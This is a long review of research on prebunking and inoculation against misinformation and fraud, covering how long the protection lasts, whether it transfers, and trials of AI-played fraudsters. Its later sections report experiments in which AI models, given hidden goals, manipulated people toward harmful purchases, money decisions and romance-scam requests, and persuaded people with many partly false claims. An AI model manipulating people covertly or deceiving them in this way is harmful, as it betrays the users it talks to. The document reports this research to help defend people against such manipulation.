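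The strongest reply to the critics is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, October 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants using signal detection theory, as the critics had. Both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more inclined to disbelieve news in general. The meta-analysis used much more data than the 2023 reanalysis, and the researchers registered their plan in advance and published their data and code.

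Its weakness is that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own extended research group, as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute. Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who both worked on the videos, are among the paper's five authors. Stafford sees no sign of a specific flaw but notes that similar experiments might share one, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot. The experiments would then not be independent pieces of evidence. Stafford ends up somewhat more favourable to inoculation than before, but notes that a separate group collected its own data in 2024 and found more scepticism without better discernment.

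Another preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. It pools individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and also uses signal detection. Inoculation did not improve discernment and made people more inclined to call items false. Media literacy lessons had the same results, as did writing a letter of advice to an older person, an exercise much like the one in AARP's telemarketing experiment. Only paying people for correct answers improved discernment.

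But this preprint is weak evidence about inoculation in particular. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation. In the extended analysis, 4,177 of 30,530 had, including 1,466 who had also received feedback. The researchers also excluded more than a quarter of the participants, because the midpoint of some rating scales had no meaning once ratings were converted to "true" or "false". Simchon and colleagues had far more data on inoculation.

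Altay and Pfänder are preparing a reanalysis that could be especially credible because neither of them belongs to the group behind the games or to its critics in Southampton. They registered their plan in advance and plan to apply signal detection to raw data from the whole field. By June 2025 they had processed 13 experiments on interventions such as warning labels and media literacy lessons. None tested inoculation, so the early results don't yet apply to it.

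### A gain that did not reappear

One *Bad News* experiment stood out even in the critics' reanalyses. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people from Indian universities and found that participants' discernment improved by 0.45 after the game, several times the usual figure. But everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards. If the later headlines were easier to judge, the score would have risen without any learning.

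Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines, giving half of them the sets in reverse order. Neither discernment (0.04) nor response bias (0.10) changed. The game didn't sharpen these players' judgement, but it didn't make them noticeably more suspicious either, so the result also fits poorly with the critics' usual account.

Seabrooke and colleagues chose the new test's sample size to detect an effect of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit of 0.10. Even participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so easier headlines may not explain the Indian result. The researchers also acknowledge that each test used very few headlines, two true and six false. With only two true headlines, one that happens to look odd can change the result of a whole experiment.

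### Recognising a tactic and recognising a falsehood

Much of the disagreement is easier to understand if we separate recognising manipulation techniques from judging facts. In the video experiments, the manipulative posts used the technique that viewers had just learned about, and the neutral posts did not. The manipulative posts also didn't have to be false. Someone who had learned to notice emotional language would do well on the test without being any better at judging facts.

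*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* tested people's ability to spot manipulation separately from their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, in five studies with 7,286 participants. The researchers based their headlines on real true and false stories and added emotional manipulation to some of each. After watching a video about emotional language, people were better at spotting the manipulation, as in earlier work, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They improved at this when the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy. Viewers may need a reminder to check emotionally worded claims rather than judge their truth by the wording.

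This suggests that the favourable and unfavourable results may both be right about what they measured. Prebunking reliably teaches people to recognise the tactics it covers. It helps them judge truth to the extent that false messages use those tactics and true messages do not, a condition researchers can create only in their test items. Recognising tactics may be more useful against fraud than for judging news, since Maria needs to notice that a caller is steering her away from checking, whatever the facts about her account.

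In all of these experiments, participants also knew that a researcher had asked them to judge short texts, either by rating their reliability or by saying how likely they were to share them. People can easily be coached to do well on such ratings. In the second experiment by Leder and colleagues, one group saw after each answer that the ideal rating was 1 for a false post and 7 for a true one. That group scored best, and a week later almost half of its members were giving false posts the lowest rating. Leder and colleagues doubted that this had much practical value, because real misinformation is rarely so clear-cut and the exercise rewarded black-and-white thinking.

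## How long does the protection last?

In most prebunking experiments, researchers test people within minutes of the lesson, but someone who practises against a simulated fraudster in March may not get a real call until October. In the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, resistance weakened after about two weeks. In newer experiments, researchers have followed people for up to three months, and how much protection they found depends heavily on how often they tested people during that time.

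### Players who kept taking tests

In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) had people play either *Bad News* or *Tetris* and then rate the reliability of headlines. In the first experiment, 151 people began and 118 took every test over the next three months. Right after the game, the *Bad News* players rated fake headlines 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale than the *Tetris* players did, and the effect did not fade, as the gap was the same at the last test. About 0.18 points of the gap had existed before anyone played. These averages come from the team's *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2020).

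In the second experiment, the researchers tested people right after the game and then not again until two months later. Of the 194 who began, 110 finished. The game had lowered players' ratings of fake headlines by half a point, and about half of that drop had disappeared by the second test. The remaining effect was no longer significant, although with only 54 players left, the researchers could easily have missed a small one.

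Players also trusted real headlines less after the game, rating them about 0.4 points lower in both experiments. Two months later, players in the second experiment trusted real headlines as much as they had at the start. In the first experiment, where testing continued, players' ratings stayed lower, though the *Tetris* players' ratings also fell. Regular testing may therefore have preserved some of the unwanted suspicion along with the protection. The evidence for this is weak because each test included only three real headlines, a measure the researchers consider unreliable.

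### Why a test works as practice

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) directly examined the effect of testing in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*. In their first study, with 503 people, some viewers of an inoculation video rated social media posts straight afterwards and again 48 hours later, while others rated posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, viewers who had taken the immediate test were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (Cohen's d = 0.42). Viewers who had not taken it were no better than the control group, who had never seen the video (d = 0.01). A second study, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, gave very similar results.

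Rating a post makes people recall and apply what they have just learned. This strengthens the memory, much as answering practice questions helps a student remember a chapter better than reading alone. The control group also rates the posts but has no lesson to practise, so comparing the groups does not remove the effect of practice. An experiment that tests everyone immediately and again a month later therefore measures the combined effect of the lesson and a practice session. People who see the same video as an advertisement get only the lesson, and their protection may be gone in two days.

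A common summary of the research, given in a consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, is that protection lasts a week or more, and three months or more with brief reminders, or boosters. In at least the three-month *Bad News* experiment, though, the only reminders players got were more headlines to rate.

The testing effect could be an advantage for a rehearsal, because a user who responds to a simulated caller is already applying the lesson. If Maria's practice app always ended by having her sort a few honest and fraudulent calls, the benefit of that exercise would be a real benefit of the app. Study results would be misleading only if researchers added a test that ordinary users never take.

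### Text, game and video over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of decay, with five experiments and 11,759 people in total. Three experiments included a booster about nine days after the lesson and a final test after about 29 days. The table shows the advantage over a control group in Cohen's d.

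| Lesson | People in the final sample | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 1,825 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 674 | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| 30-second video on emotional language | 2,220 | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text was an issue-based inoculation against a misleading petition, which suggested that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who accept that humans are causing it, which is 97. Among people who read the petition without the inoculation, the average estimate fell from 84 to 80 per cent. Among those who read the inoculation immediately before the petition, it rose from 85 to 92 per cent. The inoculation text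 also described the scientific consensus, so part of the lasting effect may come from remembering a fact, which is easier than recognising a tactic in a new setting.

The researchers tested videos and games differently, so the table doesn't establish that the protection from videos lasts longer. Everyone in the video experiment took an immediate test, whereas each *Bad News* player took only one test after the game. When the team gave separate groups of video viewers a single test each, the effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks. The experiments also lost many participants. Of the 5,703 people who provided usable answers on the first day of the video experiment, fewer than 40 per cent completed all three sessions on time.

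The effect of another game faded in a similar way. In *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, written for an EU-funded project on vaccine misinformation, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden tested a version of *Bad Vaxx* in which players detect manipulation instead of spreading it. Each person took one test, on a randomly chosen day in the following month. The players' advantage averaged 0.76 over the first ten days and about 0.3 after that, which was no longer significant. Players had also completed a feedback exercise at the end of the game and written a message to warn other people, but even this much practice did not reliably sustain the effect.

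People who played *Bad Vaxx* again after ten days had a significant advantage later in the month, measured at 0.43 between days 11 and 20 and 1.13 between days 21 and 30. These numbers are hard to believe, because protection is unlikely to have more than doubled while people were forgetting the game, and the last period included few participants. People who played twice also did not differ significantly from those who played once.

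In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to the word "long-term" in the 2025 paper's title, saying that nobody would call a vaccine effective in the long run if it worked for 30 days. The researchers kept the word, arguing that memory research uses it for anything longer than a few seconds, but they added a caution that psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

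### Do people forget, or stop caring?

There are two main explanations for why protection fades. One is that the sense of threat wears off, so people lose motivation and stop looking for counterarguments. If so, protection might grow at first, as McGuire expected, and a fresh warning should restore it later even if the warning contains no new information. The other is that people simply forget what they learned. In that case, protection should fall fastest at the beginning, people who remember more of the lesson should resist better, and a reminder of the lesson's content should help even if it doesn't alarm anyone.

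The early drop in the text experiment is consistent with forgetting, as are the results of Capewell and colleagues. To separate the explanations more directly, Maertens and colleagues tested different booster videos. One used emotional music and warned viewers about online manipulation without explaining how it works. Another explained the technique again, without the music or the warning. A third group watched the original video again. The table shows how each booster changed scores on a memory quiz and a motivation questionnaire, compared with no booster. It also shows each group's final advantage over people who had seen no inoculation video.

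| Booster | Change in memory | Change in motivation | Final advantage in spotting manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Explanation only | 0.27 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.44 |
| Original video again | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.25 |

The explanation worked best and the warning added almost nothing, which suggests that lasting protection depends more on memory than on motivation. But the warning didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment can't show what effect more motivation would have had. John Banas, who reviewed the paper, doubted that a warning without content could ever have worked, because motivated people still need something to think about, and the researchers accepted his point.

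Better memory did not always bring better protection, which is a problem for the memory account. Seeing the original video again improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, but it left people hardly better at spotting manipulation than viewers who had no booster. The *Bad News* booster, a five-minute extra chapter, also improved players' memory of the game without producing significant protection. One possible reason is that the quizzes partly measured the wrong kind of memory. One question asked which example the video had used, and a person can remember that a headline changed "serious accident" to "horrific accident" without noticing the same trick elsewhere.

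Maertens and colleagues combine the two explanations. In their model, motivation helps people take in the lesson, and memory determines how long the effect lasts. People who remembered the lesson better also resisted manipulation better in their data, but this may be because attentive people do well on both measures. The booster experiments give designers more reason to repeat the explanation than the warning, though the support comes mainly from one video.

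### The PERIL studies

Newer results come from the Polarization and Extremism Research and Innovation Lab (PERIL) at American University, which both makes and tests prebunking videos. PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* reports on two randomised studies it ran with a partner, Boundless, between January and July 2026.

The first study followed 2,394 American adults. Some watched a video about Holocaust denial that taught them to recognise manufactured doubt, the use of misleading questions to undermine settled facts. The comparison group watched nothing. Everyone then looked for the tactic in a new post unrelated to antisemitism.

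| Time of test | Recognised the tactic after a video | Recognised it without a video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| About two weeks later | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| About four and a half weeks later | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The viewers' advantage shrank by more than half because the people who had watched nothing improved by 20 points, not because the viewers' scores fell. Repeated testing may have taught that group what to look for, although easier posts or the loss of weaker participants could also explain the improvement. The viewers took the same repeated tests, so the study doesn't show how long a video protects someone who watches it once and never takes a test.

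After four and a half weeks, 57 per cent of viewers could not recall the video, but they still recognised the tactic more often than people who had never seen one. PERIL concludes that the skill lasts longer than the memory of the video. This is consistent with the memory explanation, because people often still know something after forgetting where they learned it.

The second study, with 3,698 adults, covered three other tactics. Recognition of scapegoating was 73 per cent with a video and 43 per cent without one. For false causation, the figures were 58 and 23 per cent, and for collective blame, which holds a whole group responsible for what some of its members do, they were 87 and 66 per cent. PERIL also reports that a stricter check found viewers were not simply calling everything manipulative, but gives no figures for that check.

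Viewers of the collective-blame video became better at recognising the tactic but also found the antisemitic claim slightly more credible. The same thing happened when PERIL retested the video and tried a slightly altered script. PERIL's *Prebunking Against Online Hate* (2026) describes arguing against beliefs people already hold as likely to backfire, and prebunking, which reaches people first, as free of that risk. PERIL's own result is a reason to doubt that prebunking is free of it. A rehearsal trial would need to check what people believe afterwards as well as whether they can name the tactic.

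PERIL also compared human presenters with an AI avatar labelled as AI-generated. Viewers liked and trusted the avatar less but learned just as much from it. The shortest AI video, about 20 seconds long, taught the tactic well at first, but its effect faded more over time. Because the avatar read a script rather than arguing with viewers, this supports using AI to deliver lessons cheaply but has little bearing on using it to rehearse manipulation on users.

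All of these findings come from PERIL, which made the videos, and its short brief gives no margins of error or dropout figures. To its credit, PERIL published a result that counted against one of its videos. An independent study still needs to check the month-long effect in people who weren't tested between watching a video and the final measurement.

### Boosters from a chatbot

A chatbot could make boosters much easier to provide. It could call Maria again after ten days, practice the tactic she had handled worst, and schedule the next call based on how she did, all at almost no cost. In their reply to the reviewers, Maertens and colleagues predicted that more than five boosters would very likely extend protection to many months. Nobody has tested this, and participants in their experiments had at most one booster.

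If the booster is another practice attack, however, each one exposes the user to manipulation again. Rewatching a 30-second video is a small burden. Five more practice calls from a convincing fraudster could cause more distress, or teach someone to distrust every call from the bank. Employers who keep sending simulated phishing emails must also decide how often to deceive their staff.

The booster experiments suggest a milder alternative. The most effective video in the 2025 study explained the technique again without trying to alarm viewers, and the tests that preserved the effect only asked people to judge short posts. A chatbot could send Maria a one-minute reminder and two calls to classify, one honest, and run the full simulation only occasionally. We don't know whether this would protect her as well as another live call.

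No research appears to establish how many sessions of conversational rehearsal people need or how far apart they should be. One trial of AI rehearsal with older adults followed them up after a month, but a single follow-up isn't enough to determine either. The existing figures on how quickly protection fades may not apply to conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that detect manipulation during AI conversations, points out that the evidence on prebunking comes mainly from static media, whereas in a conversation people have to act while helpful and manipulative remarks are mixed together. Until someone compares schedules directly, a designer who sets the next practice call for day ten is relying on an interval from experiments with texts, games and videos.

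## Does the protection carry over to new tactics, behaviour and live conversation?

A lesson that people remember for a month still has to work outside the lesson, which psychologists call transfer. Suppose that Maria, the user of our practice app, has rehearsed against a false deadline from "the bank". The table lists new situations she might face, from easiest to hardest, with a rating of the evidence from texts, games and videos for each.

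| What is new | Example | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | Another fake bank sets another deadline | Strong in experiments, weaker on real platforms |
| The subject | A fake landlord sets a deadline for a deposit | Fairly strong, but mostly for social media posts |
| The tactic | A caller flatters her instead of hurrying her | Very little |
| The task | She has to hang up, not answer a quiz | Mostly null results, several of them hard to interpret |
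| The opponent | The caller changes approach whenever she objects | Almost none |

### The same tactic in a new place

The laboratory experiments on prebunking videos already tested new wording and new subjects. Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote test posts on topics the videos had not mentioned, and viewers still recognised the tactics better than people who had not watched them. PERIL found the same when it tested viewers of its Holocaust-denial video on an unrelated post.

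Protection against untaught tactics has much less support. Inoculation researchers speak of "umbrella protection" and "broad-spectrum immunity". *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* uses these terms for resistance beyond the treated claims or topics, which need not include resistance to new tactics. Roozenbeek and colleagues did not test whether a video about one tactic helps against another. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky and Yesilada, whose videos protected people against both Islamist and Islamophobic content, but that is mainly evidence of transfer between topics. In the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, the attacks that the lesson had not covered still concerned the belief it addressed.

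Roozenbeek and colleagues tested whether people can still recognise manipulation techniques outside the laboratory by running two of their videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 Americans watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed some of these viewers a single headline and asked which technique it contained. One headline, for example, presented a choice between better schools and less street crime. Viewers could pick one of three answers or "none of these".

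The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half from people who had not seen a video. Viewers picked the right answer about 5 percentage points more often. This is a Cohen's h of 0.09 (h compares two percentages on roughly the same scale as d), just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect that would matter. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

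A five-point gain is reasonable for an advertisement that cost five cents a view. But every headline contained a tactic, so greater suspicion alone could have produced the gain. Viewers could also skip the advertisement, so the test compared people who chose to keep watching with people who never had that choice. The first group may have been more attentive to begin with.

Self-selection is a bigger worry in a more recent test on Instagram, which produced a much larger effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) showed young British users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation that used a made-up headline linking yoga to cancer as its example. One to ten days later, the researchers polled users on one new headline, with two possible answers. Of those who had seen the video, 60 per cent answered correctly,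 against 38 per cent of the comparison group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 per cent.

A gap of more than 20 points that lasts five months is hard to reconcile with the rapid fading that Capewell and colleagues found after a longer video on the same tactic. Only users who had watched at least half of the video could take the poll, and only about 1 per cent of users responded to it. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at spotting it, and that difference would not fade. The comparison group also scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the single question was an odd one. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that Instagram did not let them assign users fully at random.

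### From recognising to acting

The Instagram team also measured one small behaviour, clicking on a link about prebunking. About 0.31 per cent of the advertisements shown to the video group led to a click, compared with 0.11 per cent in the other group. This shows some extra curiosity about prebunking, but not that anyone resisted manipulation.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure resistance directly by tracking what people posted. They listed 967,640 accounts on Twitter, now X, that followed people who had posted misinformation. In two campaigns, they advertised either a 30-second version of the emotional-language video or a neutral video to these accounts. The group assigned the emotional-language video did not post less angry or fearful material. In the first campaign, 0.47 per cent of each group's posts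 with links pointed to unreliable sites.

This null result is weak evidence about the video's effect, because hardly anyone on the list saw it. Twitter directed the advertisements to only about 30 per cent of the listed accounts, and about a quarter of those counted as having viewed them. At most 7.5 per cent of the accounts could therefore have benefited, and the researchers could not tell which. Averaging across the whole group would have shrunk any effect on viewers to less than a tenth of its size. The researchers also found significant effects in opposite directions when they counted posts over different numbers of hours, which is a good reason to distrust field studies that report a benefit for one conveniently chosen period.

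Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why even a good lesson might barely change sharing. Most people who share misinformation seem to do so out of political loyalty or habit, and a lesson can only help those who share it by mistake. Those people also have to watch the lesson, absorb it, and see a misleading post before they forget it. Motive is less of a problem for fraud training, because nobody wants to be defrauded, but Maria still has to remember the lesson when a scammer calls.

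Reminders close to the moment of decision have a measurable but tiny effect. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes randomised trials of advertisements that reminded people to think about accuracy, with 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. On Facebook, people who had recently shared misinformation were 2.6 per cent less likely to share any in the hour after the reminder, so if 100 of them would normally have done so, about 97 still did. A quiz on spotting fake accounts had a larger effect for a week, but the people who took it retweeted less of everything. That may reflect the same general suspicion that was a problem in the studies of *Bad News*.

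Simulated feeds give researchers more control. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 3,832 people scrolled through an imitation of Twitter. Partway through, participants watched either the emotional-language video or a neutral one, then carried on scrolling, liking and sharing as they normally would.

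| Posts in the feed | Did the video reduce sharing of emotional or emotionally manipulative posts? |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | No |
| Invented posts using five different tactics, with neutral versions | No |
| Invented posts on emotional language only, with neutral versions | Yes, slightly (d = 0.16) |

The video worked only when the feed resembled a test of what the video taught. Participants had watched it minutes earlier and knew they were in a study, but nobody asked them whether a post was manipulative, and without that question most of the benefit disappeared. Real tweets are an imperfect test because an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, but that doesn't explain why the video failed with the mixed set of invented posts.

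Some results from simulated feeds are positive. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, tested 2,430 people in the UK on real examples of misinformation. Inoculation reduced engagement with these posts more than labels marking posts as false did. The effect on behaviour in simulations seems to depend heavily on the lesson and the surrounding posts.

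One advantage of rehearsal here is that Maria practises what she will have to do on a real call, which is notice pressure mid-conversation and hang up. She doesn't have to adapt a skill she learned by rating headlines. But she still has to recognise the situation when no app has announced it.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Unlike the fixed messages in most inoculation experiments, an AI model can reply to each doubt, and this makes it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them of a given position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model did, and with GPT-4.5 it changed them 52 per cent more.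 About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
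| Having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |

Tailoring arguments to the individual had the least effect, though it is what many people fear most. Two techniques that human campaigners value, recasting an argument in the listener's moral terms and drawing out the listener's own experiences, worked less well than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. The AI was most persuasive when it made many claims that sounded factual, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

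When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and the falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive.

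*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

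The people on the receiving end could hardly tell when they were being misled. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The effects faded, and among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

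These results count against training people to spot emotional tricks, because a conversation full of calm, specific and partly false claims contains few of them. The AI in the 2026 experiments used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, so someone trained to distrust heated language might trust the AI more than the humans.

But much of this persuasion may not have been manipulation. Some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, and people who change their minds after hearing good evidence need no protection. However, a listener cannot weigh 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, so reliable and unreliable models seem much the same to the listener.

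### Getting people to act

Fraudsters want people to act more than to agree, and different methods produce each result. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions, which required their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

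The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, at 16.2 points. The figure was 21.2 points for helping people plan when and how they would sign, 20.6 for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and 23.7 for an AI free to combine all the methods.

A lesson can teach people to spot escalating commitment, but all eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. An AI that can switch strategies would therefore lose little if Maria learned to resist one of them. The experiment is a limited guide to fraud, because people give up almost nothing by signing a petition and the effects were concentrated among those who already supported the cause.

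### Hidden aims and slow trust

An AI adviser with a concealed aim is closer to what rehearsal designers worry about than the AI in the political experiments, which argued for a position. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI, and rated them again. One AI tried to help, a second had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of established psychological tactics.

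| Type of AI | Moved towards a harmful purchase | Moved towards a harmful response to a conflict | Called the AI helpful (purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28% or 36% | 13% | 98% |
| Hidden aim | 61% or 62% | 42% | 87% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 60% | 42% | 79% |

(The paper gives two different figures for some of the purchase results.) The AI's hidden aim led to the harmful choices, and adding the tactics did not increase their number. In the purchase scenarios, the tactics made the AI easier to detect. Without being asked, 29 per cent of participants who faced the AI with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those who faced the AI with only the hidden aim. A lesson in tactics would therefore help most against the AI that was easier to detect, even though the AI with only the hidden aim did as much harm. The AI with tactics also relied heavily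 on making people feel good, and used urgency in only 3 per cent of its replies about purchases.

A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about real money. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting them is a poor way to judge how much danger a user is in.

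Some manipulators avoid pressure until they have earned trust. In romance scams, criminals spend weeks or months building affection before they mention an investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, both presented as human. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent did what it asked at the end, compared with 18 per cent for the human. The sample is very small, but the tactic is worth taking seriously because participants had nothing suspicious to notice for most of the week, and a ten-minute practice call cannot reproduce trust built that slowly. Commercial safety filters also detected none of the romance-scam conversations that the researchers gave them, apparently because each message looked harmless.

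### Could a rehearsal teach checking instead?

Designers can reply that a rehearsal could go beyond naming tactics and train habits that work whatever the manipulator does. Maria doesn't need to work out which tactic a caller is using if she always hangs up and rings the number on her card. That habit would protect her from a caller who hurries her, charms her or recites 37 plausible facts. One of the harmful options in Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios was a product that did not exist, and a quick search would expose such a product however pleasant the adviser was.

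In the persuasion experiments, limiting the AI to short, slow replies cut its effect by about 4 points out of 14. Users might also get some of this benefit by asking for one claim at a time, with its source. This is a guess, since the researchers imposed the limit on the AI and did not teach it to users. Waiting before making a decision might help too, because the effects faded considerably, but 40 per cent of the effect in the 2025 study remained after a month, so waiting overnight may not be enough.

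There is little direct evidence for training such habits. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a short list of tips, such as checking whether a source is reliable, improved people's detection of false headlines (d = 0.20). The emotional-language video improved people's judgement of true and false headlines only when a reminder about accuracy was added. In both cases, people were judging headlines with advice they had just read. Nobody in the AI persuasion experiments was trained to check claims before the conversation, so the results cannot show whether people would keep checking once an AI gave them plausible reasons not to.

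## What happened when an AI played the manipulator?

Most of the direct evidence on practising against an AI comes from three trials published in 2026. In two of them the AI played a fraudster, and in the third it disputed true beliefs. People who practised against the fraudsters did better straight afterwards than people who only read about fraud, though the gain was very small in the larger of the two trials. The third trial's result depends on the method of analysis. Whether being attacked caused any of the improvement is much less clear.

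### How the AI attacked

Deng and colleagues built a system called ROLESafe and tested it with 144 people aged 50 or over at a community centre in China. Everyone first read the same material about the signs of fraud. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups:

- **Experiencers** chatted with a scammer, played by the AI model GPT-4o, in a window that looked like the messaging app WeChat.
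- **Helpers** used the same window to talk a fraud victim, also played by GPT-4o, out of trusting a scammer.
- **Observers** read finished conversations between a scammer and a victim.
- **Readers**, the control group, did nothing more after the reading.

Each participant had one conversation about investment fraud and one about health fraud. Each conversation included three signs of fraud, such as a promise of high returns at low risk, a claim to be a financial expert and a pitch for an investment in homes for older people. The researchers told the AI to use no other tricks, and they stayed in the room. Participants knew the exercise was about online fraud, but they learned only afterwards that an AI had played the other person.

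Yuan and colleagues built a more forceful AI fraudster. Students spoke or typed to a character with a face and voice chosen for the scam, such as a stern, deep-voiced official for a fake credit check. At each turn, they could pick one of three ready-made replies or write their own. The AI then dropped the role, explained the tactics it had used, reviewed the student's choices, and gave advice and a score out of 100. The comparison group read an official article and a real case about the same type of fraud.

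The chatbot in Szabó and colleagues' MindFort system was a milder opponent. It disputed a true belief, such as that people should brush their teeth every day, but then asked the user to look for evidence against its own claim and praised them for finding some. When one person said that brushing might depend on the toothpaste, it asked how they could find out which toothpastes were abrasive.

The final sample had 61 people, who each took four lessons on different subjects. Every lesson ended with a persuasive essay full of misinformation. Immediately before the essay, participants debated the chatbot in one lesson, read an essay in favour of the true belief in another, and wrote refutations of four misconceptions in a third. In the remaining lesson they had no preparation.

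### Better scores on fraud tests

After each practice conversation, Deng and colleagues showed participants a new scam conversation and asked which of six listed signs it contained. They scored the answers with a formula that rewards correct choices and penalises wrong ones:

score = 2 × correct choices ÷ (choices made + signs present)

The scoring formula penalizes indiscriminate suspicion only lightly. If the conversation contains three of the six signs, someone who picks two of those three and one wrong one scores 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.67. Someone who picks all six scores 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 3), which is also 0.67.

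Experiencers and helpers both scored significantly higher than readers. Observers also averaged higher than readers, but the difference could have been due to chance. The paper gives the average scores only in a chart, but its test statistics imply that experiencers and helpers outscored readers by a fairly large margin.

However, the test was similar to the practice. Both seem to have used the same three signs, so a participant whose practice scammer had promised high returns then had to find that promise in someone else's conversation. This is good evidence that people can recognise a tactic in new wording a few minutes later, but we can't tell from it whether they would notice a tactic the AI had not used on them.

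Yuan and colleagues used a more general test, with eight multiple-choice questions about fraud. The 391 students who had faced the AI averaged 35.60 points, and the 455 who had read the article averaged 34.73. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 35.06, but only 35.60 fits its other results.) The difference is statistically significant (p = .026) but tiny (Cohen's d = 0.15). The average student who practised with the AI scored higher than about 56 per cent of those who read the article.

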